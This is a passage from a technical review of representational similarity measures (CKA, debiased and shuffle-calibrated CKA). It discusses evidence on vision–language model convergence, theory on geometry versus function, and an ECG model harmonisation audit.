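HSICᵤ(K, L) = [ tr(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2(1ᵀK̃L̃1) / (n − 2) ] / ( n(n − 3) )

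The first term multiplies the similarities between different inputs, and the other two do the centring without reintroducing the diagonal. Debiased CKA uses this estimator in both the numerator and the denominator of the cosine. Tang and colleagues got a debiased score of 0.001 on the random data that had scored 0.976.

Debiased CKA can be slightly negative, because chance can move it above or below zero. Shi and colleagues show that, if both terms in the denominator are positive, its average over shuffles is exactly zero and its standard deviation is √(2/(n(n − 3))), where n is the number of inputs. Neither depends on width. The standard deviation is 0.014 for 100 inputs and 0.0004 for 3,325.

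This version is still biased, although some papers call it "unbiased CKA". The HSIC estimates are unbiased, but their ratio is not, and Xiong and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. They also identify a second bias that arises when the recorded neurons are a sample from a larger population. The terms in the denominator of CKA then compare each neuron with itself, which makes them too large and lowers the score. This bias is a serious concern for brain recordings, but it matters less for artificial networks, where researchers can usually record every unit in a layer.

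Murphy and colleagues showed the effect of the correction by comparing two image-recognition networks with brain recordings of people looking at the same images. They had functional MRI scans for 720 images and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields, for 1,854. They computed each score with the images in the correct order, with the brain responses shuffled, and with random numbers in place of the brain responses.

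Ordinary CKA gave high scores for random numbers. Correctly ordered MRI data scored only slightly higher than shuffled MRI data, and the scores for ordered and shuffled MEG data did not differ. Debiased CKA was zero for random and shuffled data, slightly positive for correctly ordered MRI data, and zero for correctly ordered MEG data. Only the debiased scores reproduced an earlier finding that early visual areas match a network's early layers and later areas match its later layers.

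Shuffled brain responses scored differently from random numbers of the same shape, and Murphy and colleagues suggested that ordinary CKA detects a general signature of brain data. A simpler explanation is that the two kinds of data differ in participation ratio. Voxels (the small volumes that a scanner measures) tend to respond alike, so brain data has few effective dimensions and a low baseline. Independent random numbers have many effective dimensions, even when each column is given the mean and spread of a real voxel, as in the control that Murphy and colleagues tried.

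### Calibration by shuffling

Debiasing works for CKA, but other measures have their own baselines and often no formula to correct them. The method in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* works for any measure with a known maximum:

1. Compute the score s with the rows correctly paired.
2. Shuffle the rows of one representation and compute the score again. Repeat this at least 200 times.
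3. Put s together with the shuffled scores, sort them, and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold τ.
4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

After calibration, a perfect match still scores 1, and unrelated representations score zero about 95% of the time. The rescaling in the last step matters as much as the subtraction. In the example with correlations of 0.5, the raw scores were 0.91 with 100 inputs and 0.39 with 3,325, and their baselines were 0.88 and 0.19. Both calibrated scores are about 0.25 or slightly less, close to the true value. Gröger and colleagues found that calibrated and debiased CKA agree closely on synthetic data.

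Shuffling assumes that the rows are interchangeable. If the data include several recordings from each patient, recordings from the same patient resemble one another, and an unrestricted shuffle breaks up these groups as well as the pairing. The shuffle must then keep the groups intact, for instance by moving all of a patient's recordings together.

Researchers often compare two models by scoring every layer of one against every layer of the other and reporting the highest score. Two models with 30 layers each give 900 chances for a high score. Many studies don't correct for this, but the method does. Gröger and colleagues call this problem the depth confounder, and they call the inflation from having many features the width confounder. In their simulations, the highest score between two unrelated models rose with the number of layers.

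To solve this, they repeat the whole search inside each shuffle. They apply one reordering to every layer of the second model, recompute the score for every layer pair and keep the highest. The threshold is set from these maximum scores. Calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum does not work as well, because the search still favors pairs that score high by chance.

### Do vision and language models converge?

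Gröger and colleagues used the method to re-examine the main evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues had reported that vision models and language models become more alike as the language models improve. Gröger and colleagues used the same 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia and 204 pairs of models. For each measure, they correlated the best score over all layer pairs with the language model's capability.

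| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Gaussian CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours (10) | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The last measure takes each image's ten nearest neighbours in the vision model and its caption's ten nearest neighbours in the language model, and finds what fraction they share. Its chance level is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, for models of any width, so calibration lowers the score only slightly. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are near each other, but not on the overall geometry. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

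Calibration largely removes the increase in global similarity with capability, but all 204 pairs of vision and language models still beat the shuffled baseline at the 5% level on both global and local measures. The models therefore do share some global geometry. Their agreement about neighbours does not seem to extend to exact distances, because Gaussian CKA with a very small bandwidth scored near 1 before calibration and near zero after it.

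The row for debiased CKA is odd because the correlation fell from 0.65 to −0.01 after the thresholds were subtracted. Debiased CKA already has a baseline of zero, and for 1,024 inputs the standard deviation of a shuffled score is about 0.0014, so the thresholds are small and subtracting them should hardly affect a trend.

### Calibrating a maximum can create its own trend

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues published a follow-up that disputes part of this conclusion. They used the same images and captions with four families of language models and 17 vision models. For several tests they preregistered their predictions, recording both the predictions and the rules for judging them before running the experiment.

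They argue that the threshold for a maximum over layers depends mainly on the layer pair with the highest baseline, which may not be the pair with the highest score. In the BLOOMZ family, the highest baseline was in the first two layers of the language model for all but one size, while the highest scores mostly came from near the end. From the smallest BLOOMZ model to the largest, the best raw score rose from 0.336 to 0.384, and the threshold rose by about the same amount, from 0.135 to 0.184, so the trend disappeared after calibration. But the threshold for the pair with the highest score stayed between 0.107 and 0.121.

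The next table gives the rank correlation between linear CKA and the size of the language model, averaged over the vision models.

| Family (number of sizes) | Best layer pair, raw | Best layer pair, calibrated | Middle layers, calibrated | Last layers, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ (5) | 0.89 | −0.02 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| LLaMA-1 (3) | 0.68 | −0.85 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| OpenLLaMA (3) | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
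| Pythia (7) | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

When the layers are fixed in advance, calibrated CKA still rises with model size in every family. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that global convergence disappears, though two of the families have only three sizes, too few for a significance test to be very informative.

Shi and colleagues preregistered a prediction that calibration would lower the Pythia trend for the best layer pair by at least 0.10, but it fell by only 0.034. They correctly predicted from each model's own activations which Pythia models would have higher thresholds in all 307 comparisons where they expected a material difference. But they did not anticipate how fast the raw scores would rise, at about 0.024 per doubling of model size compared with 0.006 for the threshold. Effective dimension can therefore predict the correction, but not whether a trend will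 remain after it.

They also preregistered a rule for deciding whether the original pattern appeared in their own 136 pairs of models, and by that rule it did not. After calibration, the correlation between linear CKA and capability went from 0.49 to 0.43, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed at 0.52. With three larger models added, CKA's correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.40, and they could no longer tell from the data whether CKA loses more than shared neighbours do. Their collection lacks the largest LLaMA model, which may partly explain the difference from the earlier study. They could not explain why debiased CKA collapsed in that study, since in their own data it barely moved, from 0.37 to 0.36.

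The depth confounder was tiny in these models. Searching over many layer pairs raised the average shuffled maximum by 0.00006 above the highest single-pair baseline. Nearly all of the confounding came from differences in effective dimension.

Some of the results do not favour convergence. In LLaMA-1, the debiased score for the best layer pair falls slightly with model size even before calibration, with a correlation of −0.38. The rise in raw CKA for that family therefore looks like an artefact, as Gröger and colleagues would expect. Like the earlier studies, Shi and colleagues clipped extreme activations before comparing models. Without clipping, the BLOOMZ trends at the middle layers reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for shared neighbours. The evidence for local convergence therefore also depends on whether the analyst clips extreme activations.

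Neighbour overlap also depends on the number of images, because ten neighbours out of 256 cover a much wider region than ten out of 16,384. When Shi and colleagues enlarged a set of captioned photographs from 256 to 16,384, the typical overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. It was still well above chance in the largest set, and it stayed roughly stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of images. A preregistered test with a different kind of text model confirmed this stability. "Local" agreement here means agreement about roughly the nearest 1% of items, and it gets weaker at finer scales.

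Raw CKA over the best layer pair is therefore poor evidence for global convergence between models, and its calibrated version is poor evidence against it. Debiased CKA between layers chosen in advance avoids both problems. It rises with model size in all four families when the activations are clipped, so models may still converge globally.

### "No relationship" is a weak rival

Shuffling breaks every connection between two representations, so a score above the shuffled baseline shows only that some connection exists, which few people would doubt when both models were given the same images. For example, a photograph of a snowfield is brighter than one of a cave, and any two networks that respond to brightness will both reflect this difference, whether or not they have learned anything else in common. A shuffled baseline cannot distinguish a shared model of the world from shared sensitivity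 to brightness or a tendency to separate the same few classes.

Gröger and colleagues fed the same random inputs to pairs of unrelated, untrained networks. Raw CKA rose with width, while calibrated CKA stayed at zero, so sharing inputs does not guarantee a positive calibrated score. But their inputs were Gaussian noise, in which no two inputs are meaningfully more alike than any other two. Photographs and sentences have structure that even an untrained network can preserve, so the result may not hold for them.

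Tang and colleagues gave 200 questions to seven language models, none derived from another, and found debiased CKA scores between 0.61 and 0.80, with an average of 0.69. When they replaced all the models' weights with random ones, the average dropped to 0.46, presumably because similarly worded questions stay close together even in an untrained network. The shuffled baseline for debiased CKA is zero, so even the untrained networks would look substantially alike if shuffling were the only baseline.

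The appropriate baseline therefore depends on the claim. Untrained copies are a better baseline for the claim that training made two models similar, and here training raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.69. If the claim is that one model derives from another, the baseline should be models trained separately. Tang and colleagues found that base models and their instruction-tuned versions had an average debiased score of 0.80 at one layer, against 0.65 for unrelated pairs, but the two groups overlapped. One Qwen model scored 0.685 with an unrelated model and 0.674 with its own tuned version.

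### Baselines for a change of input

When one network receives native and harmonised versions of the same recordings, it is even less plausible that the two sets of representations are unrelated. The chance baseline is still useful because it shows how much of the range from 0 to 1 scores can occupy. With 100 recordings and 768 equally spread features, a conversion that completely destroyed the representation would still score about 0.88. Someone who expected a score near zero from such damage would mistake it for a mild change.

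If this view is right, raw CKA between native and harmonised features should fall towards a stable value as the number of recordings grows, while debiased CKA should stay about the same. Anyone with the activations can check this. If raw and debiased CKA already agree at 3,325 recordings, finite-sample inflation does not explain the high scores. If they disagree, debiasing could change the ranking of the six ECG models, because inflation raises raw CKA more for models with more effective dimensions.

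When each row represents a token, the number of rows can make a sample look larger than it is. A hundred recordings with 50 tokens each give 5,000 rows, but tokens from the same recording resemble one another, so a fair shuffle would have to move whole recordings.

Even a well-chosen baseline doesn't show how far a score must fall below 1 before a readout for a diagnosis gets worse. Gröger and colleagues acknowledge that representational similarity has no ground-truth scale, and shuffling cannot provide one.

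## The view that geometry cannot show what a model encodes

A chance baseline can show that two representations have something in common, but not whether they share anything that affects the models' answers. Some researchers doubt that any measure of geometry could show this, because networks can compute the same function with very different geometries, and different functions with the same geometry.

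### Four meanings of "the same"

The claim that two models encode the same thing can mean that:

- they place the inputs at the same relative distances from one another;
- a linear readout can recover the same information from either;
- one can stand in for the other without changing the answers;
- they contain the same internal features and combine them by the same mechanism.

Linear CKA directly compares only the distances. A score of exactly 1 also means that every linear readout of one representation has a counterpart in the other, but a lower score does not necessarily mean that information is missing.

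Saying that one model can stand in for another can mean that their outputs match, or that a new predictor would do equally well using either model's representations. Two networks with identical last hidden layers but different output weights meet the second condition, but they can give opposite answers. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* uses the second meaning when it describes representational similarity as sufficient for functional similarity.

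CKA is furthest from measuring mechanism. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) argues that any similarity measure based on activations depends on the choice of inputs and on how the weights happen to implement the function. It proposes comparing the weights instead, which needs no data but works only for networks with particular activation functions.

### The same function with a score near zero

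*Contravariance Theory* proves that two networks can compute the same function while their linear CKA tends to zero. The construction needs only two features. Suppose feature p has the values 3, 1, 2 and 2 on four inputs, and feature q has the values 2, 2, 3 and 1. The output, p + 2q, is then 7, 5, 8 and 4.

Network A has three hidden units that compute p, each with output weight 1/3, and one that computes q, with output weight 2. Network B has one hidden unit that computes p, with output weight 1, and three that compute q, each with output weight 2/3. Both networks output p + 2q on every input.

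After centring, p and q are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Three copies of a feature carry three times the variance of one, so most of A's variance lies along p and most of B's along q. With M copies instead of three, the variances are in the ratio M to 1 in A and 1 to M in B, and the cosine between the Gram matrices is

CKA = (M·1 + 1·M) / (M² + 1) = 2M / (M² + 1)

The score is 0.8 for two copies, 0.6 for three, 0.2 for ten and 0.02 for a hundred. Subtracting a chance baseline would not help. With a hundred copies, randomly reordering the four inputs would give an average score of 0.34, so the networks look less alike than unrelated ones.

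Rescaling can have the same effect as copying if the units are ReLUs, which replace negative values with zero and pass positive values unchanged. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten doesn't change the network's output, but it gives the unit as much variance as a hundred copies combined. Two networks with two hidden units each can therefore compute the same function and have a linear CKA of 0.02.

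A low score therefore does not show that two models compute different things. In this example, only the distances differ. The two models have the same features, and a linear map converts either representation exactly into the other.

### Deep linear networks

The two-feature example shows that function and geometry can vary independently, but not how much freedom a network has in general. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) fully characterizes that freedom for linear networks with two layers of weights. The hidden representation of an input x is W₁x and the output is W₂W₁x. The analysis requires a convex, differentiable loss such as squared error, a hidden layer at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output, and weights that achieve the lowest possible training error. It makes no assumptions about the structure of the training data or how the network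 found its weights.

Part of the freedom comes from invertible maps of the hidden layer, which W₂ can undo. The hidden layer can also carry information that the task does not need, as long as W₂ ignores it or cancels its effect. Braun and colleagues divide the optimal networks into four overlapping classes according to what else they minimise.

| Type of solution | What it minimises besides training error | Hidden geometry |
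|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | The size of the combined map W₂W₁ | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm | The size of the hidden activations and of W₂ | Unique up to rotation |
| Minimum weight-norm | The size of W₁ and of W₂ | Unique up to rotation |

They illustrated the freedom of the general solutions with a task in which a network learns where items belong in a hierarchy of categories. In one optimal network, the hidden-layer representations of the items formed the shape of an elephant. In a minimum representation-norm network, items close together in the hierarchy had similar representations. In a minimum weight-norm network, the geometry reflected both the hierarchy and the statistics of the inputs.

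Braun and colleagues let networks drift at random among the optimal solutions and compared them using RSA. The scores of the least-squares networks fluctuated unpredictably, even between networks with the same function. Scores between minimum-norm networks stayed constant, but a minimum representation-norm network and a minimum weight-norm network did not match perfectly, even when they computed the same function. The conclusion carries over to linear CKA, which uses the same Gram matrices after centring them.

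Linear regression from one hidden layer to another was no more reliable as a guide to function, because its accuracy depended mainly on the types of solution and much less on whether the functions matched. Among networks with the same function, accuracy was lowest when a minimum-norm representation was used to predict a least-squares one, which carries irrelevant information that the minimum-norm one lacks. Networks can therefore compute the same function without having the same distances or the same linearly readable information.

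### Nonlinear networks and nearly equal outputs

Braun and colleagues also trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. They then adjusted the network until its hidden activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing its predicted class for any training image.

Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, give a more general account for networks with one nonlinear hidden layer. They show that a broad class of weight changes that preserve the network's function can only add, duplicate or rescale hidden features. Added features can leave the output unchanged because their contributions cancel or their output weights are zero, but they still contribute to the Gram matrix.

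For ReLU-type networks, the range of possible RSA scores against a fixed reference grows with width up to a limit that does not depend on the function. If the test inputs are affinely independent, as they usually are when there are fewer inputs than dimensions, the range extends from almost −1 to almost 1 for any reference. The proof guarantees the whole range once a layer has P(P − 1)/2 − 1 more units than the function needs, where P is the number of inputs. For 1,000 inputs that is 499,499 extra units, so the extremes may be out of reach for ordinary networks. Smaller distortions can require few extra units. In one example with four inputs, adding a single feature, duplicated and rescaled, moved a network's geometry towards that of a network with a different function.

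These results concern hidden layers, where later weights can compensate for a change, but the final layer has less freedom. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) covers models that score each possible output by the dot product of a vector for the input and a vector for the output, as many classifiers and language models do. If two such models assign the same probabilities to every output for every input, and their vectors span the whole space, an invertible linear map connects their final representations. The same information can then be read linearly from both models, but their linear CKA can still be low because the map can stretch some directions more than others.

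Even this guarantee requires exact equality. Nielsen and colleagues built pairs of models whose input vectors were fixed and very different. They then lengthened the output vectors, so that each model put more of its probability on one label. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation between the representations stayed at about 0.001 or below. When two classifiers are both almost certain that a picture shows a cat, differences in how they rank "dog" and "spaceship" hardly affect the divergence but can require very different geometries.

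### What can restore the link

Separately trained networks often have similar geometries, which is puzzling if geometry is so free. Braun and colleagues looked for a pressure that would favor the constrained solutions. They showed that robustness to noise in the weights selects a unique geometry, that of the minimum representation-norm solutions. Good performance on a second dataset is not enough, since networks with arbitrary geometries can achieve it too. Robustness to noise in the inputs is also not enough, because it selects the least-squares solutions. In ReLU networks, they found that weight noise harmed rescaled networks and those with extra units more than the original trained ones, although networks with duplicated units were harmed less because the noise in the duplicates partly averaged out.

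Theiss and colleagues show that choosing the smallest weights can have a similar effect in nonlinear networks. Making a ReLU unit's activations larger requires larger incoming weights but allows smaller outgoing ones, and the total size of the weights is smallest at one balance between the two. If a network has several copies of the unit, each copy's activations shrink until the copies together contribute as much variance as a single unit would. In the two-feature example, this would give A and B the same Gram matrix and return their score to 1. Under certain conditions, the smallest weights give the same geometry at every width, with each feature weighted by its contribution to the function.

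*Contravariance Theory* instead assumes that networks are minimal, meaning that their layers have no redundant units. It proves that if two minimal networks solve a sufficiently hard task and a linear map connects their representations at two adjacent layers, their individual units also match, apart from scale and order. Counting each distinct feature once, at a standard scale, then gives a linear CKA of 1.

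Theiss and colleagues dispute how much task difficulty can explain. They argue that people usually train larger networks for harder tasks, so the number of possible implementations need not shrink. *Contravariance Theory* replies that a network can have many redundant parameters and still use most of the units in a given layer, and it cites the continuing gains from larger language models as a sign that the added capacity is useful. That is some evidence against widespread redundancy, but raw CKA also depends on the scale of each feature. Two networks could use every unit and still score poorly because they scale the same features differently. The paper suggests pruning units or narrowing layers and retraining, which would test for redundancy but not for differences in scale.

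### What a high score guarantees

The link is stronger in the other direction. A theorem in *Contravariance Theory* guarantees that when linear CKA is close to 1, scaled Procrustes and ridge regression both give a close fit. Scaled Procrustes allows rotation and uniform rescaling. Ridge regression fits a penalised linear map from one representation to the other and measures how much of the variance the map predicts.

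The theorem bounds the misfit. In terms of the target representation's participation ratio, PR, the bound for the best linear fit becomes

unexplained share of variance ≤ √( 2r(1 − CKA) / PR )

Here r is the rank of the difference between the two Gram matrices after rescaling one to the size of the other. It is at most the total number of features in the two representations. In the earlier four-input example, where deleting the weaker feature gave a score of 0.970, r is 2 and PR is 1.47. The bound guarantees that the remaining feature predicts at least 71% of the original variance, and it actually predicts 80%.

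For large representations, the score must be much closer to 1 before the bound guarantees anything. With 768 features on each side, an effective dimension of 50 and the largest possible r, it guarantees nothing below a score of 0.984, 22% of the variance at 0.99, and 75% at 0.999. These are worst cases, and the bound improves if the rank is fixed and no direction has almost zero variance.

A close fit on average can still miss a direction with little variance. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (Cloos, Li and colleagues, 2024) calculates the effect of replacing one direction with noise of the same variance. Suppose a representation has two directions, with 90% and 10% of the variance, and noise replaces the weaker one. Linear CKA drops only to about 0.99, because it squares the variances, while the cosine version of Procrustes drops to 0.90.

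They also adjusted random numbers to maximise their similarity to recordings from monkeys' brains. In one dataset, the monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the motion of moving dots. Even when CKA was close to 1, a decoder identified the monkey's task less accurately from the adjusted numbers than from the real recordings. For the same dataset, a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA, but not the reverse. This is compatible with the theorem, whose guarantee can be very weak until the score is extremely close to 1. A high score below that level shows agreement only in the directions that carry most of the variance.

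Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, considers two tasks that use the same encoder but have no labels in common. The representations are identical, so linear CKA is 1, but the errors on the two tasks change separate sets of output weights. Even a perfect CKA score therefore cannot show whether training the output layer on one task would help with the other. The argument does not rule out benefits from training the shared encoder.

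### When the weights stay fixed

Two separately trained networks can duplicate or rescale features without changing the output, because each has its own output weights to compensate. When one network receives both native and harmonised inputs, the same weights process both. If harmonisation multiplies a feature by ten, nothing later in the network divides it by ten. A low score is therefore harder to dismiss as a harmless difference in implementation, but it still does not show that the output has changed.

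In the next table, the output weights stay at 1 for p and 2 for q while the hidden activations change in two ways.

| Input | Original (p, q) | Values of p and q swapped | Moved along a direction the output ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 2) | (2, 3) | (5, 1) |
| 2 | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (3, 1) |
| 3 | (2, 3) | (3, 2) | (0, 4) |
| 4 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Outputs | 7, 5, 8, 4 | 8, 4, 7, 5 | 7, 5, 8, 4 |
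| Linear CKA with original | 1 | 1 | 0.128 |

Swapping the two features preserves every distance but changes all four outputs. Adding multiples of (2, −1) changes the distances enough to lower the score to 0.128, but the outputs stay the same because 2 − 2 × 1 is zero. Real readouts also have many directions in which the features can change without affecting the outputs. A linear readout that produces scores for five diagnoses from 768 features has at least 763 independent directions of this kind.

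On this view, linear CKA and the performance of a fixed readout can therefore disagree in either direction when inputs change. Fitting a new readout would restore the performance lost in the swap, because the swap removes no information. But a new readout could not recover a diagnosis if harmonisation had erased the low-variance direction it depended on, even if the CKA score stayed close to 1.

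## One network, native and harmonised inputs

If similar geometry means shared structure, a change of input format that lowers linear CKA should also make readouts worse. But if geometry and function can vary independently in a network with fixed weights, CKA may fall without readouts getting worse. Duan's ECG audit measured both CKA and readout performance on the same recordings, and other researchers have run comparable tests with brain recordings, speech and images.

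### The ECG audit

Duan's benchmark compares six pretrained ECG models by how interpretable their representations are. Because the models take different input formats, a difference between two models might really be a difference between two formats. To check this, Duan ran 21,799 ten-second recordings through each frozen model under the native protocol and three harmonised ones:

- lead, which gives every model the same eight leads (the ECG term for channels) and calculates the other four from them for models that take twelve;
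- temporal, which converts the full 10 seconds to 250 samples per second, or 2,500 points, and then adapts the length to what each model accepts;
- joint, which does both.

Duan then measured how well single features track 49 concepts, such as heart rate and the duration of the QRS complex (the main spike of each heartbeat). For each concept, Duan picked the final-layer feature with the strongest correlation on 4,096 training recordings and took the absolute value of its correlation on the 3,325 test recordings. The mean concept correlation is the average of these values. The changes in the table are relative to the native protocol, and the last column compares the joint features with the native ones.

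| Model | Native input (leads × points) | Mean concept correlation, native | Change, lead | Change, joint | Linear CKA, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-MEM | 12 × 2,250 | 0.3891 | −0.0000 | −0.0131 | 0.770 |
| CARDIAC-FM | 12 × 5,000 | 0.2922 | +0.0000 | −0.0058 | 0.991 |
| ECG-FM | 12 × 5,000 | 0.3166 | −0.0000 | −0.0048 | 0.997 |
| CSFM | 12 × 2,500 | 0.3321 | −0.0004 | −0.0004 | 1.000 |
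| HuBERT-ECG | 12 × 2,500 | 0.2923 | +0.0006 | +0.0006 | 1.000 |
| ECG-JEPA | 8 × 2,500 | 0.4380 | +0.0000 | +0.0000 | 1.000 |

The losses in the first three rows come from timing, since the temporal protocol alone produced the same figures. ST-MEM's score is so low because its native input is the middle 9 seconds of each recording, while its harmonised input squeezes all 10 seconds into the same 2,250 points.

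Both measures put the three models in the same order, but the relative differences are much larger in linear CKA. ST-MEM lost 0.230 of linear CKA and CARDIAC-FM lost 0.009, a ratio of about 25, while ST-MEM's loss of correlation was only 2.3 times as large as CARDIAC-FM's. Converting the CKA scores to angles, about 40 degrees for 0.770 and 8 degrees for 0.991, reduces the first ratio to five. The ratio of 2.3 is uncertain, as the 95% confidence interval for the loss of correlation is 0.0067 to 0.0196 for ST-MEM and 0.0022 to 0.0095 for CARDIAC-FM, and the two intervals overlap.

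ST-MEM lost about 3% of its mean correlation but kept the second-highest correlation of the six models under every protocol. Someone who saw only the score of 0.770 might have rejected it as too sensitive to its input format.

The order of all six models by mean correlation was also the same under every protocol. Duan takes this as a sign that the differences between models mainly reflect what the encoders learned. The stable order suggests that these differences in format do not explain the ranking, but the ranking was unlikely to change anyway. HuBERT-ECG and CARDIAC-FM were only 0.0001 apart in the native ranking, but CARDIAC-FM was already the lower of the two, and harmonisation lowered it further. All other neighbouring models were at least 0.0155 apart, more than the largest loss in the audit.

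### How much the inputs changed

Under the lead protocol, every model scored at least 0.9999 against its native features. The leads had hardly changed, so these scores are not strong evidence of robustness.

An ECG has six limb leads, and electrodes on the two arms and the left leg determine all of them. Lead I is the voltage between the arms, lead II the voltage between the right arm and the left leg, and lead III the voltage between the left arm and the left leg. Lead III is therefore always the difference between the other two, and the remaining limb leads are also fixed combinations of I and II:

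III = II − I
aVR = −(I + II)/2
aVL = I − II/2
aVF = II − I/2

Duan kept leads I and II and the six chest leads, and rebuilt the other four with these formulas. A standard recording already satisfies the same formulas, so the rebuilt inputs differed from the originals only slightly, in rounding and scaling. ECG-JEPA takes only eight leads and needed no rebuilt leads. A test of robustness to missing leads would have to remove a lead that the others cannot replace exactly, such as a chest lead.

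The temporal protocol also changed the input little for three of the models. CSFM, HuBERT-ECG and ECG-JEPA natively take 2,500 points, the length of the common grid, and all three have joint scores of 1.000. The input changed more for the other three. CARDIAC-FM and ECG-FM natively take 5,000 points, and passing their signals through a grid of 250 samples per second removes any frequency above 125 cycles per second. ST-MEM received a different portion of each recording.

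The last column of the table therefore does not rank the models by robustness. ECG-JEPA's score of 1.000 and ST-MEM's 0.770 reflect very different changes in input, and ECG-JEPA's representation might have changed as much as ST-MEM's if its input had too. The fairest comparison is between CARDIAC-FM and ECG-FM, which take inputs of the same size. CARDIAC-FM's representation changed slightly more, and it lost only 0.001 more correlation.

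### Fresh or fixed features

The meaning of the stable correlations depends on how Duan chose the features. Duan states that the choice used only training recordings and stayed fixed for the test recordings, but does not make clear whether the features were chosen again under each protocol or kept from the native one. Duan describes repeating the measurement under all four protocols, which suggests a new choice each time, but the wording fits either procedure.

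When the audit chooses a feature for each concept separately on native and harmonised inputs, some feature still tracks each concept about equally well. It might be a different feature, though, and a readout that relied on the original one would then fail. When the audit keeps the features chosen on native inputs, the same features still track the same concepts. This is stronger evidence of robustness, because a rotation of the representation would usually spread each concept over other features and lower the correlations.

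Even the stronger version would miss some failures. Adding a constant to a feature or multiplying it by a positive number does not change its correlation, and taking the absolute value also hides a change of sign. Suppose a feature tracks QRS duration equally well in both formats but is always 20% higher after harmonisation. Its correlation would be the same in both, but a diagnostic threshold set on native recordings would flag too many patients. Linear CKA would also miss this if all the features grew by the same 20%.

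A single feature is also a weak readout. Averaged over five depths of each network, Duan's best single features had correlations between 0.30 and 0.42, depending on the model. Ridge regression on all 768 features reached 0.65 to 0.77. Much of the linearly readable information is therefore in combinations of features, which the audit did not test on harmonised inputs.

### Changes that leave the score at 1

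Chan and colleagues classify linear CKA as a measure of geometry because it ignores rotation and uniform rescaling. Either change can break a readout with fixed weights, and so can a constant shift, as the four-input example shows. The original points are (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and a readout that flags any input whose first feature is above 1.5 flags only input 1. The next table shows three changes to all four inputs, with the readout unchanged.

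| Change | Linear CKA | Mean cosine per input | Root-mean-square distance moved | Inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Add 4 to the first feature | 1 | 0.12 | 4.00 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Rotate by 90 degrees | 1 | 0 | 2.24 | None |
| Halve both features | 1 | 1 | 0.79 | None |

Linear CKA is 1 in every row, although the readout fails after each change. Fitting a new readout would fix all three failures. The cosine between an input's old and new vectors reveals the shift and the rotation but not the halving, because cosine does not depend on length. Only the distance between the two vectors reveals all three changes.

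For this reason, *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) uses both linear CKA and per-input cosine to compare language models fine-tuned on clean and corrupted data. The paper points out that if training on corrupted data only rotated the representation, CKA would stay near 1 however low the cosine fell. Its cosine is centred, so, like CKA, it would not detect a shift common to all inputs. The two measures gave similar patterns across layers in the paper's experiments, so pure rotation does not seem to have been the main effect.

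### Added variation

Harmonisation can also change each recording differently. Resampling, for example, might disturb some heartbeats more than others. In the simplest case, the representation changes from X to X + E, where E is centred and its features are uncorrelated with those of X, so that XᵀE = 0.

Let C = XᵀX and S = EᵀE. The numerator of linear CKA is ‖(X + E)ᵀX‖²_F, which reduces to ‖C‖²_F because the term EᵀX is zero. In the denominator, (X + E)ᵀ(X + E) reduces to C + S for the same reason. Dividing ‖C‖²_F by the product of ‖C‖_F and ‖C + S‖_F gives

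CKA(X, X + E) = ‖C‖_F / ‖C + S‖_F

The score therefore depends on which features the new variation affects, as well as how much of it there is. In the four-input example, C has 8 and 2 on its diagonal. A change that adds 0.71 to one feature for inputs 1 and 2 and subtracts 0.71 from it for inputs 3 and 4 is uncorrelated with both original features, and its squared values sum to 2. The table shows the effect of making this change to each feature.

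| Feature that receives the variation | Diagonal of C + S | Linear CKA | Correlation of the feature with its old values |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (strong) | 10, 2 | 0.809 | 0.89 |
| Second (weak) | 8, 4 | 0.922 | 0.71 |
| A new third feature | 8, 2, 2 | 0.972 | – |

The change with the higher score does more harm. When the variation falls on the first feature, the readout with a threshold of 1.5 still picks out input 1, and the second feature is unaffected. When it falls on the second feature, its values go from 0, 0, 1 and −1 to about 0.71, 0.71, 0.29 and −1.71. A native readout that identified input 3 by checking whether the second feature was above 0.5 would now miss input 3 and flag inputs 1 and 2. A new linear readout could not identify input 3 either, because the point for input 3 now lies inside the triangle formed by the other three points.

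In a large network, the score can stay high despite a great deal of added variation. For example, suppose a representation has 768 features and an effective dimension (participation ratio) of 50, and the added noise has the same total variance as the representation. If the noise also has the same covariance, the score is 0.5. If the noise is spread evenly over all 768 directions, the score is about 0.91 in a large sample, even though every direction in which the representation has less than average variance contains more noise than signal.

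*The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) gives a bound for any small change, whether or not it is correlated with X. The paper compares a language model's activations with and without a system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. Leaving out smaller terms, the bound is

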